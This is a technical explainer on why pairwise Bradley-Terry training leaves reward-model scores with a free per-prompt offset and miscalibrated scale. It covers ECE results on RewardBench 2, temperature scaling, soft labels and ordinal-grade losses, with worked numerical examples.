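# Why pairwise ranking training does not give reward models calibrated probabilities, and how pointwise losses and score-mean constraints are used to correct it

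## What pairwise training fixes and what it leaves free

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a completion (a candidate answer to the prompt) and returns one number, the score, meant to be higher for better completions. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model to people's preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling completions from it and scoring them with the reward model. Scores are also used outside reinforcement learning, for example to choose among several answers to one question or to decide which examples to keep in a training set.

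Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads one prompt with two completions and marks the better one, so each record consists of a prompt x, a chosen completion y_c and a rejected completion y_r. The record does not show whether the chosen completion was excellent or only less wrong than the other. Comparisons within a prompt therefore determine only the probability that one completion is chosen over another, not the probability that a single completion is good. Readers easily confuse the two, especially once a sigmoid has mapped the score to the range from 0 to 1. Even Lambert's chapter on reward models first describes the output as a probability that a text is "of high quality", and only then narrows this to the probability that it is the chosen answer in a pair.

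### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score, p_i = exp(r_i), and divides numerator and denominator by exp(r_i), the expression becomes σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12. For a reward model r and two completions of one prompt,

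P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most likely. That amounts to minimising, on average over the records, the Bradley-Terry loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen completion scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

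In this formula, σ of the difference in utility is the share of annotators who prefer the first completion, under assumptions set out by Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every completion has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each completion and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. A normal distribution of biases would give a different curve, so the sigmoid is a modelling choice as well as a convenience.

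### Two probabilities and the meaning of calibration

A user of a reward model may want either of two probabilities. The preference probability is the chance that a judge prefers one completion to another, and the reward model estimates it as the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The acceptance probability is the chance that one completion, taken alone, is good. People who apply a sigmoid to a single score usually want the acceptance probability.

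*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) represents acceptance and preference in one model. Annotators can reject every completion offered, an "outside option" borrowed from the economics of consumer choice. The model treats rejection as another item in the comparison, with a utility that varies by prompt because people tolerate a small error more readily in a poem than in a factual answer. Let R be a completion's utility minus the utility of rejection. Then σ(R) is the probability that the completion is accepted, and σ(R₁ − R₂) is the probability that the first of two completions is preferred to the second. So R is the logit of the acceptance probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), and preferences depend only on differences between logits.

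A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% should turn out positive, and the same must hold at every other level of confidence (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the deviations in one number. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, finds the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the cases.

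Suppose a model gives 50 completions an acceptance probability of 0.70, and 35 of them are good. It gives another 50 completions 0.90, and 30 of them are good. The first bin has a gap of zero and the second a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The bins are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. If the model had given all 100 completions the overall rate of 0.65, the ECE would have been zero, but the predictions would have been useless for telling good completions from bad.

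In principle, the Bradley-Terry loss is well suited to learning preference probabilities. It is log loss applied to comparisons, and log loss is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. Let p now be the share of judges who prefer the first completion of a pair, and Δ the difference between the two scores. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero exactly when σ(Δ) = p. So at the ideal optimum, pairwise training fixes both the order of the completions and the scale, the factor by which score differences are stretched. Real training can miss that optimum, typically by making the differences too large. Even the ideal optimum does not determine the acceptance probability.

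### Why the offset is free for each prompt

Take any reward model r and any function C that assigns a number to each prompt, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For two completions of the same prompt,

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + C(x) − r(x, y_r) − C(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = Δ.

Adding an offset C(x), which depends only on the prompt, to a reward r gives a second reward r′ with the same difference Δ between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss, −log σ(Δ), depends only on Δ, so the loss and its gradient with respect to Δ, σ(Δ) − 1, are the same for r and r′ on every record. No amount of comparison data within prompts can therefore favour one over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states this result as a proposition about the preference likelihood, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the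 Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason.

The gradient of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected score. These sum to zero, so training pushes the two scores apart without pushing their mean up or down. The push weakens as Δ grows.

Statisticians have long known that Bradley-Terry scores have one free constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that the scores of a finite set of items are determined up to one shared constant if the comparisons link all the items into a single strongly connected network. Developers collect comparisons within prompts, so the network splits into one piece per prompt, and each piece has its own constant. *ResponseRank* concludes that if a data set compares poems only with poems and code only with code, a comparison of utilities between the two "is not grounded".

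Comparing completions of different prompts would constrain the shift C(x). If a pair takes one completion from prompt x₁ and the other from prompt x₂, the shift changes the score difference by C(x₁) − C(x₂), so it changes the loss unless C(x₁) = C(x₂). Sun and colleagues also argue for collecting such data, but because completions of different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes annotators' choices more reliable. Even if the data linked every prompt to every other, adding the same constant to all the scores would leave the loss unchanged. A reward model trained on such data could rank completions across prompts but would not supply the zero point that an acceptance probability needs.

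### Four completions

Prompt A has two bad completions, which annotators would accept with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02. Prompt B has two good ones, with probabilities 0.98 and 0.90. The logits are −2.197 and −3.892 for A and 3.892 and 2.197 for B. The difference within each prompt is 1.695, so the preference probability is σ(1.695) = 0.845 for both. Drawing an independent verdict on each completion and keeping only the cases where exactly one passes gives the same figure. For either prompt, the better completion passes alone with probability 0.098 and the worse one with probability 0.018, and 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.018) = 0.845.

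Now add an offset of 7.197 to the logits for prompt A and an offset of −4.892 to those for prompt B.

| Completion | Acceptance probability | Its logit | Score with offset | Sigmoid of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 0.10 | −2.197 | 5.000 | 0.99 |
| A, worse | 0.02 | −3.892 | 3.305 | 0.96 |
| B, better | 0.98 | 3.892 | −1.000 | 0.27 |
| B, worse | 0.90 | 2.197 | −2.695 | 0.06 |

The shifted scores give the correct preference probability for both prompts. Their expected Bradley-Terry loss is 0.43 per comparison, the same as for the true logits and the lowest that any scores can reach when judges split 84.5 to 15.5. Yet the sigmoid of a single score is near 1 for the two completions that almost everyone would reject, and low for the two that almost everyone would accept. The preference probabilities have an ECE of zero, but the sigmoids have an ECE of 0.85 when read as acceptance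 probabilities.

A pointwise loss, which compares one completion's score with a label for that completion alone, distinguishes the two sets of scores. For the better completion of A, the expected log loss is 0.33 at the true logit and 4.51 at a score of 5.0. Outcome reward models, which are trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, use this type of loss, so it makes sense to read the sigmoid of their output as an estimated probability of correctness.

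### What a shared network does with the freedom

The proof shows that the loss permits offsets as bad as those in the table, but not that trained reward models have them. A reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights, not from a separate adjustable number for each completion, so what it learns from one prompt can affect its scores on another.

In a simplified reward model, r(x, y) = w·f(x, y) + v·g(x), where f collects features of the completion, such as a factual error or a refusal, and g collects features of the prompt alone, such as its length or topic. When completions of one prompt differ in factual errors, training on comparisons between them gives errors a negative weight, which also lowers the scores of both completions of another prompt if both contain errors. Part of the offset is therefore a genuine estimate of quality. However, v·g(x) is the same for both completions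 in a comparison and cancels in the difference, so v receives no gradient. The simplest example is the bias in a reward model's last layer, which adds the same number to every score and keeps its initial value unless a regulariser changes it. In a deep network the two kinds of feature mix, and an update that widens one score difference usually also shifts the level of many other scores.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much useful information the learned offsets carry. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a data set with four responses per prompt, each rated by annotators for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used each of six public reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts. The selected responses had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve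 reference responses to the same prompt, which preserves the ranking within each prompt but removes most of the offset its scores share. For the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, this lowered the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.33, 0.26 and 0.15 points. If the offsets were arbitrary, removing them should not have lowered the ratings.

Other measurements in the same work suggest the opposite. On HelpSteer2, a later data set, human ratings hardly vary from prompt to prompt: the estimated share of their variance that lies between prompts is −0.01. For the three pairwise reward models that share is 0.45 to 0.64, so about half of the variance in their scores comes from differences between prompts that the human ratings don't show. All the released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested also gave lower mean scores to responses on the longer half of the single-turn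 prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference. The pairwise loss cannot be the whole explanation, since the three reward models in the core group that learned from pointwise ratings also had between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.57. On this evidence, the offsets of public reward models are informative but imprecise, much better than those in the table but still far from an anchored scale.

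### Uses in which the offset cancels

Best-of-n sampling draws n completions for a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Adding C(x) to all n scores does not change which is highest. In the example, best-of-n sampling correctly picks the better completion of A, even though annotators would reject that completion nine times in ten.

Several reinforcement learning algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sample a group of completions for each prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each completion's reward. Every reward in the group includes the same offset C(x), so the subtraction cancels it. Subtracting the mean of a batch that spans many prompts removes only the average offset, so each prompt's deviation from that average remains.

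The usual objective of RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial language model π₀. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) sums the numerator over all completions so that the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing r by r + C(x) multiplies the numerator by exp(C(x) / λ), multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and leaves π* as it was. This is a statement about the optimum. On the way there, with a finite number of samples, a large offset adds noise to the gradient estimates unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline for each prompt.

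Prompt offsets also don't affect evaluations that keep the prompts fixed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski include the case where one reward model compares two language models on the same prompts. Each prompt's offset enters both averages, so it cancels in the difference between them.

These cases show why the offset could stay unconstrained for so long with little complaint: the standard pipeline trains a reward model on score differences and then uses little else from it.

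### Uses in which the offset matters

**Thresholds.** If a system shows an answer only when its score exceeds a fixed value, the offset directly affects which answers it shows. With a cut-off at a sigmoid of 0.5, a system using the shifted scores in the example accepts both bad completions and rejects both good ones. Rho and Lee object to best-of-n because it returns the least bad candidate when every candidate is bad. In their experiments, the number of such failures more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32, and a reward model with an outside option, combined with a calibrated threshold, cut false acceptances by 70%. They also warn that the anchor is accurate only if the label frequencies in the training data are. If annotators reject 20% of single completions and a developer rebalances the training set to half rejections, every score drops by 1.386, and a completion with a true acceptance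 probability of 0.90 gets a predicted probability of 0.69.

Thresholds on ordinary scores transfer poorly between data sets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, which drew on different sources and annotators.

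Keeping the top half of the four completions by shifted score retains the two bad ones. The same error occurs, less severely, when developers pool responses to thousands of prompts and keep the highest-scoring fraction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and some by regression on the ratings of individual responses. The regression models led by 0.016 rating points at choosing the best of four responses to one prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. They led by 0.180 points (interval 0.124 to 0.244) at keeping the top 30% of responses across prompts. Ratings contain more detail than binary choices, so the missing anchor may not explain the whole gap. In a narrower comparison, between regression models trained with and without the term for each pair's mean rating, the gap was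 0.060 points.

**Nonlinear transformations of the reward.** Some developers pass scores through a sigmoid or clip them before reinforcement learning. The offset then no longer cancels, because it determines where on the curve a prompt's scores lie. In the example, the two true acceptance probabilities differ by 0.08 for both prompts. After a sigmoid on the shifted scores, the difference is 0.03 for A and 0.21 for B, so the language model gets a signal seven times as strong from B. Clipping at 3 removes the score difference for A, since both of its scores are above 3. The size of the difference, Δ, matters in the KL-regularised objective because the ratio between the probabilities of two completions contains exp(Δ / λ). Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to match the true reward only up to a strictly increasing transformation, because optimisation depends on order. Their argument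 holds for picking the best of several samples but not for the KL-regularised objective.

**Ensembles.** To guard against the errors of a single reward model, developers may train several and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by taking the minimum or the median. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these statistics are meaningless if each reward model has its own C(x). The offsets can then change which completion wins, even within one prompt. Suppose one reward model scores two completions 2.0 and 1.0, and another scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The minimum scores are 0.5 and 0.9, so the second completion wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change how it ranks the completions, but the minimum scores become 2.0 and 1.0, so the first completion wins. When the offsets differ this much, the minimum always comes from the reward model with the lowest offset. The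 mean is safe within a prompt, since the offsets only add a constant to it, but it is less cautious than the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the cautious statistics and added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Their reward models for factual consistency were trained on labels for individual examples and needed no such adjustment.

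## Measured calibration of public reward models on RewardBench 2

An offset shared by two scores cancels in their difference, so it cannot distort a preference probability. If preference probabilities are wrong, the score differences are wrong. These differences are often too large, so the reward model ranks completions fairly well but is overconfident about the ranking. The Bradley-Terry loss is strictly proper, so it should prevent this, but only if one score per completion can describe how annotators choose and there is enough data to estimate how often they prefer each completion. Preference data sets often violate both conditions.

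### How score differences grow too large

If a reward model scores the chosen completion 2 points above the rejected one, the preference probability is σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. If training multiplies all the scores by 3, the order stays the same, but the difference becomes 6, the probability rises to 0.998 and the loss drops to 0.002. For a pair in the wrong order, with a difference of −2, the same scaling raises the loss from 2.127 to 6.002, so only misordered pairs limit the scale. If every pair's scores differ by 2 points, tripling the scores lowers the average loss whenever the model misorders fewer than 3.1% of the training pairs.

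A large network may order every training pair correctly, which makes the data separable. Each term of the loss then has the form −log σ(cΔ), where Δ is positive and c is the factor that multiplies all the scores. This falls towards zero as c grows, so no finite scale minimises the loss. The scale of the finished model depends on when the developer stops training and on regularisation such as weight decay, neither of which is necessarily related to how often annotators agree.

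Data sets with one hard label per pair are easy to separate. If 70 of 100 annotators would prefer completion A to completion B, the data set still records only one label. Across many similar pairs the labels would split 70 to 30, and a model that could not tell those pairs apart would learn a probability of 0.70, with an average loss no lower than 0.61. A network that memorises details of each pair can fit every label separately and bring the training loss close to zero, but it then gives extreme probabilities on new pairs.

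Developers also remove pairs that would keep a reward model's probabilities closer to 50%. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose annotators graded the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Its developers merged the two stronger grades and discarded the pairs with the other two. Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B. 40 find A much better, 20 find A slightly better, 30 find B slightly better and 10 find B much better, so A wins 60% of the votes. Without the slight preferences, A wins 40 votes out of 50, or 80%, and the score difference that minimizes the loss rises from 0.41 to 1.39. A model that fits the filtered votes correctly will therefore overestimate how often annotators prefer A.

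Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of annotators rank three completions A, B, C, another third rank them B, A, C, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer A to C. Odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, but only 67% of annotators prefer A to C. With unlimited comparisons, equally many for each pair, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 0.47, 0 and −0.47. They give A a 62% chance of beating B and a 72% chance of beating C, when both should be 67%. Neither more data nor rescaling all the score differences by the same factor would fix this.

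### Four candidates per prompt

The RewardBench 2 benchmark (Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, each prompt comes with four candidate responses, exactly one of which is correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses these five categories to measure the calibration of all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. It leaves out two models trained by quantile regression, because their outputs don't have the interpretation that the test requires.

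The test relies on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. With scores r₁ to r₄ for the four candidates, the probability that candidate i is the best, its top-1 probability, is

P(i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

This formula is a softmax, and with two candidates it reduces to the sigmoid of the score difference. Thies and colleagues pooled the four probabilities from every prompt and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-width bins, counting a response as positive if it was correct.

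The offset cancels in a softmax, as it does in a score difference, so the test result depends only on score differences within a prompt.

That holds if Thies and colleagues exponentiated the scores, which isn't entirely clear from their appendix. Their formula for reward models is rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄), a ratio of raw scores. The strengths in a Plackett-Luce model must be positive, and a Bradley-Terry reward model outputs their logarithms, so the scores need exponentiating first. Thies and colleagues note in a footnote elsewhere that ranking models often output log scores, and they exponentiated the outputs of the Plackett-Luce models they trained themselves. They don't mention this step in the appendix on reward models.

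The two formulas can give very different results. For scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the softmax gives the leading candidate a probability of 0.95, while the raw ratio is 0.63. Adding 10 to each score leaves the softmax at 0.95 but lowers the raw ratio to 0.31. For scores of 1, −1, −1 and −1, the raw ratio is −0.5, which cannot be a probability. Since nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss keeps scores positive, raw ratios would probably have produced many such values, so the printed formula is more likely shorthand for the softmax. If the raw ratio was used, the measured errors partly reflect arbitrary offsets in the scores.

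### Calibration and accuracy

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. They compared the models' ranking by ECE with their rankings by benchmark score. The correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, though imperfect. Among the categories, it was strongest for focus, which tests whether a reward model can detect off-topic responses, and for safety. It was weakest for mathematics and for precise instruction following, where a response must satisfy constraints that a program could check. Thies and colleagues suggest that focus and safety allow degrees of correctness, which a reward model's confidence can reflect, whereas a small error makes a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

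Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Take a reward model so overconfident that it gives its favourite candidate a probability near 1 and the other three a probability near 0, and suppose its favourite is correct for a share a of the prompts. The top bin then contains a quarter of all predictions and has a gap of 1 − a. The bottom bin contains the other three quarters, and a share (1 − a)/3 of its responses are correct. So

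ECE = ¼ · (1 − a) + ¾ · (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2.

At an accuracy of 70% the ECE is 0.15, and at 80% it is 0.10. Ranking models this overconfident by calibration gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Calibration adds information only where models differ in how well their confidence matches their errors. Pooling predictions also offers a simpler explanation for the differences between categories. A category with many prompts influences the pooled error more than one with few, so it should correlate more strongly with that error.

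A reward model can have a low ECE without being accurate. For example, a model that gives all four candidates the same score, and so a probability of 0.25 each, has an ECE of zero.

RewardBench 2 also measures calibration against labels of correct or incorrect, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss used in pairwise training fits how often annotators prefer one response to another. Suppose that for every prompt 80% of annotators would choose the correct response as the best, with the rest split evenly among the other three. A reward model that reproduced these shares exactly would give the correct response 0.80 and each of the others 0.067. All the responses in the upper bin would be correct and all those in the lower bin incorrect, so the ECE would be ¼ · 0.20 + ¾ · 0.067 = 0.10. The extremely overconfident model with 80% accuracy has the same ECE, even though this model is perfectly calibrated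 to the annotators' choices and is underconfident only relative to the benchmark's labels.

Thies and colleagues prove that neither top-1 calibration nor calibration on pairs implies the other. In the example with three groups of annotators, each completion is the favourite of one third of the annotators, so equal scores would give perfect top-1 probabilities, but they would also give 0.50 for every pair, where the true share is 0.67. Conversely, the scores that fit the pairs best give top-1 probabilities of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of one third each.

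Thies and colleagues saw a similar effect on two small data sets of film and political-party rankings. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of items and corrected its probabilities with a fitted sigmoid. These pairwise probabilities were well calibrated, but the Plackett-Luce distribution they reconstructed from them was poorly calibrated. Preference probabilities for the reward models in the RewardBench 2 test could therefore be better or worse calibrated than their top-1 probabilities.

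### Several correct answers

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 contains prompts with more than one correct answer, sometimes with more than four responses to score. For example, if a prompt asks for any prime number below 20, a reward model should give 7 and 13 nearly the same score and 15 a clearly lower one. Tests with one correct response per prompt don't measure whether a model gives equally good answers similar scores.

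Thies and colleagues excluded the category because it doesn't suit predictions of a single best response. Top-1 probabilities must add up to 1, so five equally correct answers can have at most 0.20 each. In a calibration test based on correctness, these probabilities would appear severely underconfident.

The exclusion removes the prompts that would show an inflated scale most clearly. If a reward model scores the answer 7 three points above the equally correct answer 13 because of some detail of wording, it predicts that 95% of judges would prefer 7. Judges who care only about correctness would have no such preference. A test with a single correct response penalises large score differences only when the reward model ranks a wrong response above the correct one. A reward model could therefore become more accurate on that test while still separating equally good responses by arbitrary amounts.

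### Preference probabilities on pairs

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, directly measured the calibration of preference probabilities. It tested reward models built on the Qwen3 language models and trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. The test pairs come from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Such data list the preferred response first, which would give every pair the label "first response preferred", so the evaluation also includes each pair with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

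For models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, every method gave an ECE below 0.1. The smaller models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, and the few confident ones were slightly too confident. *RewardUQ* also found that larger models brought diminishing returns on its combined score for accuracy and uncertainty, and attributes this to their greater overconfidence. But the comparison included only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. So the results show that pairwise training can produce fairly well-calibrated preference probabilities when developers select for calibration, but they are less informative about public reward models whose developers selected for accuracy alone.

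In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 with the Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on RewardBench. The model misordered 433 pairs. In these pairs it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, with some margins as large as 20. A margin of 3.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.98 for the wrong response. Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors, but only one in fifty of its 0.98 predictions should be wrong. An average margin of 3.8 across all the errors is hard to reconcile with calibration.

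### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for a wrong scale is temperature scaling, which divides every score difference Δ by a number T. The developer chooses the T that gives the probabilities σ(Δ/T) the lowest log loss on comparisons not used in training. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. If every difference is 6 points and the model orders 88% of these held-out pairs correctly, the best temperature is 3, because σ(6/3) = 0.88.

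Dividing by a positive number preserves every ranking, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy. It also doesn't require a new kind of label. But it has only one parameter, so it can correct only the overall level of confidence. If a reward model is overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry, one temperature will be a compromise between the two. The method also can't correct the fitted differences in the example of the three groups of annotators described above, because some are too large and others too small.

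Temperature scaling doesn't correct the offset either. In the earlier table of four completions, the better response to prompt A had a score of 5.0, although annotators would accept it only one time in ten. At a temperature of 3, the score becomes 1.67, and its sigmoid is still 0.84. Estimating an acceptance probability requires labels for single completions, which can be used to fit a different calibrator.

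In reinforcement learning, the optimal policy depends on r/λ, where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the KL penalty, so dividing the reward by T has the same effect as multiplying λ by T. Developers who tune λ until the language model behaves well therefore often correct an inflated reward scale without knowing it. The scale still matters when a developer adds the scores of two reward models, because the one with the larger score differences dominates the sum. It also matters when a developer keeps only the pairs on which a reward model is at least 90% confident.

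### Several verdicts on one pair

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities after training. With more informative labels, the training loss itself can have a finite optimum. Suppose that several annotators judge the same pair, and let Z be the share who prefer the first completion. Training can use this share as a soft label in the loss

L = −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ).

This loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share. For Z = 0.88, increasing the score difference from 2 to 6 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.72, even though the model orders the pair correctly. The observed share is itself an estimate, with a standard error of 0.14 for ten annotators and a true share of 0.70.

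In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with temperature scaling on language models that judge between two responses, not on reward models. The difference between a judge's logits for the answers "A" and "B" corresponds to the difference between two reward scores. They also trained judges to write down a probability, using two methods with the same annotation budget. The first was supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten verdicts each, with the average verdict as the target. The second was reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one verdict each, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is the verdict, 0 or 1. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true share of verdicts that are 1.

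| Judge | Method | ECE | Squared error against ten verdicts | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Logits, uncorrected | 0.129 | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised, ten verdicts per prompt | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reinforcement, one verdict per prompt | 0.088 | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Logits, uncorrected | 0.210 | 0.178 | 73.8% |
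| Qwen-2.5-7B | Temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Supervised, ten verdicts per prompt | 0.134 | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Reinforcement, one verdict per prompt | 0.102 | 0.089 | 85.8% |

Fitting a single number reduced the ECE by 36% for Gemma and 27% for Qwen. For Gemma, this gave a lower ECE than either form of retraining, though the judges trained by reinforcement learning were much more accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that many prompts with one verdict each are a better use of a fixed budget than fewer prompts with ten verdicts each. This suggests that single hard labels are not a problem in themselves if the training set is varied enough to prevent memorisation. However, the two conditions also differed in training method. Supervised training on text treats a probability as a string of characters, so it gives no special credit for a near miss such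 as 0.69 for 0.70.

Li and colleagues generated the verdicts in this experiment by prompting another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with randomly chosen personas to imitate a varied population. The judges therefore learned the spread of simulated opinion and may be less well calibrated to disagreements among real annotators. In a separate test on the PandaLM data set, the Gemma judge agreed with human annotations in 73% of cases, but this measures accuracy, not calibration.

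Averaging annotators' verdicts is not enough when they disagree in ways that no single score can represent. According to Thies and colleagues, Halpern and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward functions whose combined prediction is calibrated to the distribution of annotators' choices. In the example with A, B and C, three equally weighted reward functions, one for each group, would reproduce all three shares of 67% by voting. *ResponseRank* instead trains a single reward model to capture how strongly people prefer one response to another, to improve the calibration of its Bradley-Terry probabilities.

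### Graded preferences

Collecting ten verdicts per pair is expensive, but many data sets already record how strongly each annotator preferred a response, which is a cheaper source of information. Liu and colleagues convert these grades into soft labels: 1 for better, 0.75 for slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for slightly worse and 0 for worse. They propose telling annotators what the numbers mean, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response.

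The conversion is valid if the expected label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 0.80, for example, 60% of annotators could answer "better" and 40% "same", since 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.80. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that graded and binary labels give the same expected loss and therefore the same ideal optimum. Graded labels have lower variance (0.06 in the example, compared with 0.16 for binary labels), which leaves less noise to fit when data is limited. In their experiments, finer grades improved ranking accuracy, and so did replacing some of the clear preferences with ties while keeping the number of pairs the same.

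Calibration depends on whether annotators use the grades as instructed. In the earlier example with 100 annotators, the conversion gives an average label of 0.625, close to the 60% of votes that A received. But if annotators choose "slightly better" for responses that only 60% of people would prefer, the label of 0.75 raises the target difference for those pairs from 0.41 to 1.10.

Other uses of grades can make the scale worse. Llama 2 subtracted a margin of up to 3 from the score difference before applying the sigmoid, so that strong preferences would produce large differences. If 88% of annotators strongly prefer one response and the rest strongly prefer the other, the loss with a margin of 3 is lowest at a difference of about 4.9, compared with 2 without the margin. Read as a preference probability, σ(4.9) is 0.99 instead of 0.88. Weighting strong preferences more heavily also distorts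 frequencies. With a weight of 3 for strong preferences and 1 for slight ones, the share for A among the 100 annotators rises from 60% to 70%.

### Learning what the grades mean

In HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, annotators grade each comparison from −3 (first response much worse) to +3 (much better). Afsharrad and colleagues model these grades with ordered logit, a standard statistical method for ordered categories that doesn't require assigning numbers to the grades in advance. Six thresholds divide the range of score differences into seven intervals, one per grade, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. The probability of a grade of k or higher is σ(Δ − ζ), where Δ is the score difference and ζ is the threshold just below grade k. The probability of exactly grade k is the probability of k or higher minus the probability of k + 1 or higher, and the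 loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotators' grade.

With a score difference of 1.5 and thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, the first response gets grades 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.23, 0.32 and 0.18, so it wins with probability 0.73. The probability of a tie is 0.15, and the second response wins with probability 0.12. The ordinary formula σ(1.5) gives 0.82, which matches neither the first response's overall probability of winning, 0.73, nor its probability of winning when there is no tie, 0.86. Calculating preference probabilities from such a reward model therefore requires its thresholds as well as its scores.

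The scores and thresholds can still grow without limit if the score difference for every training pair lies within the interval for its observed grade. Multiplying the scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 then moves each difference farther from the edges of its interval, which makes the observed grade more probable. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss falls towards zero as this factor grows, as it does for separable binary data. They add a penalty of λ (here not the KL weight) times the sum of the squared thresholds. In their experiments, the thresholds and scores kept growing without the penalty but settled at finite values with λ at 0.1 or 1. The scale at which growth stops depends on λ, so calibration would require choosing λ by its effect on held-out probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues instead selected finished models by ranking accuracy.

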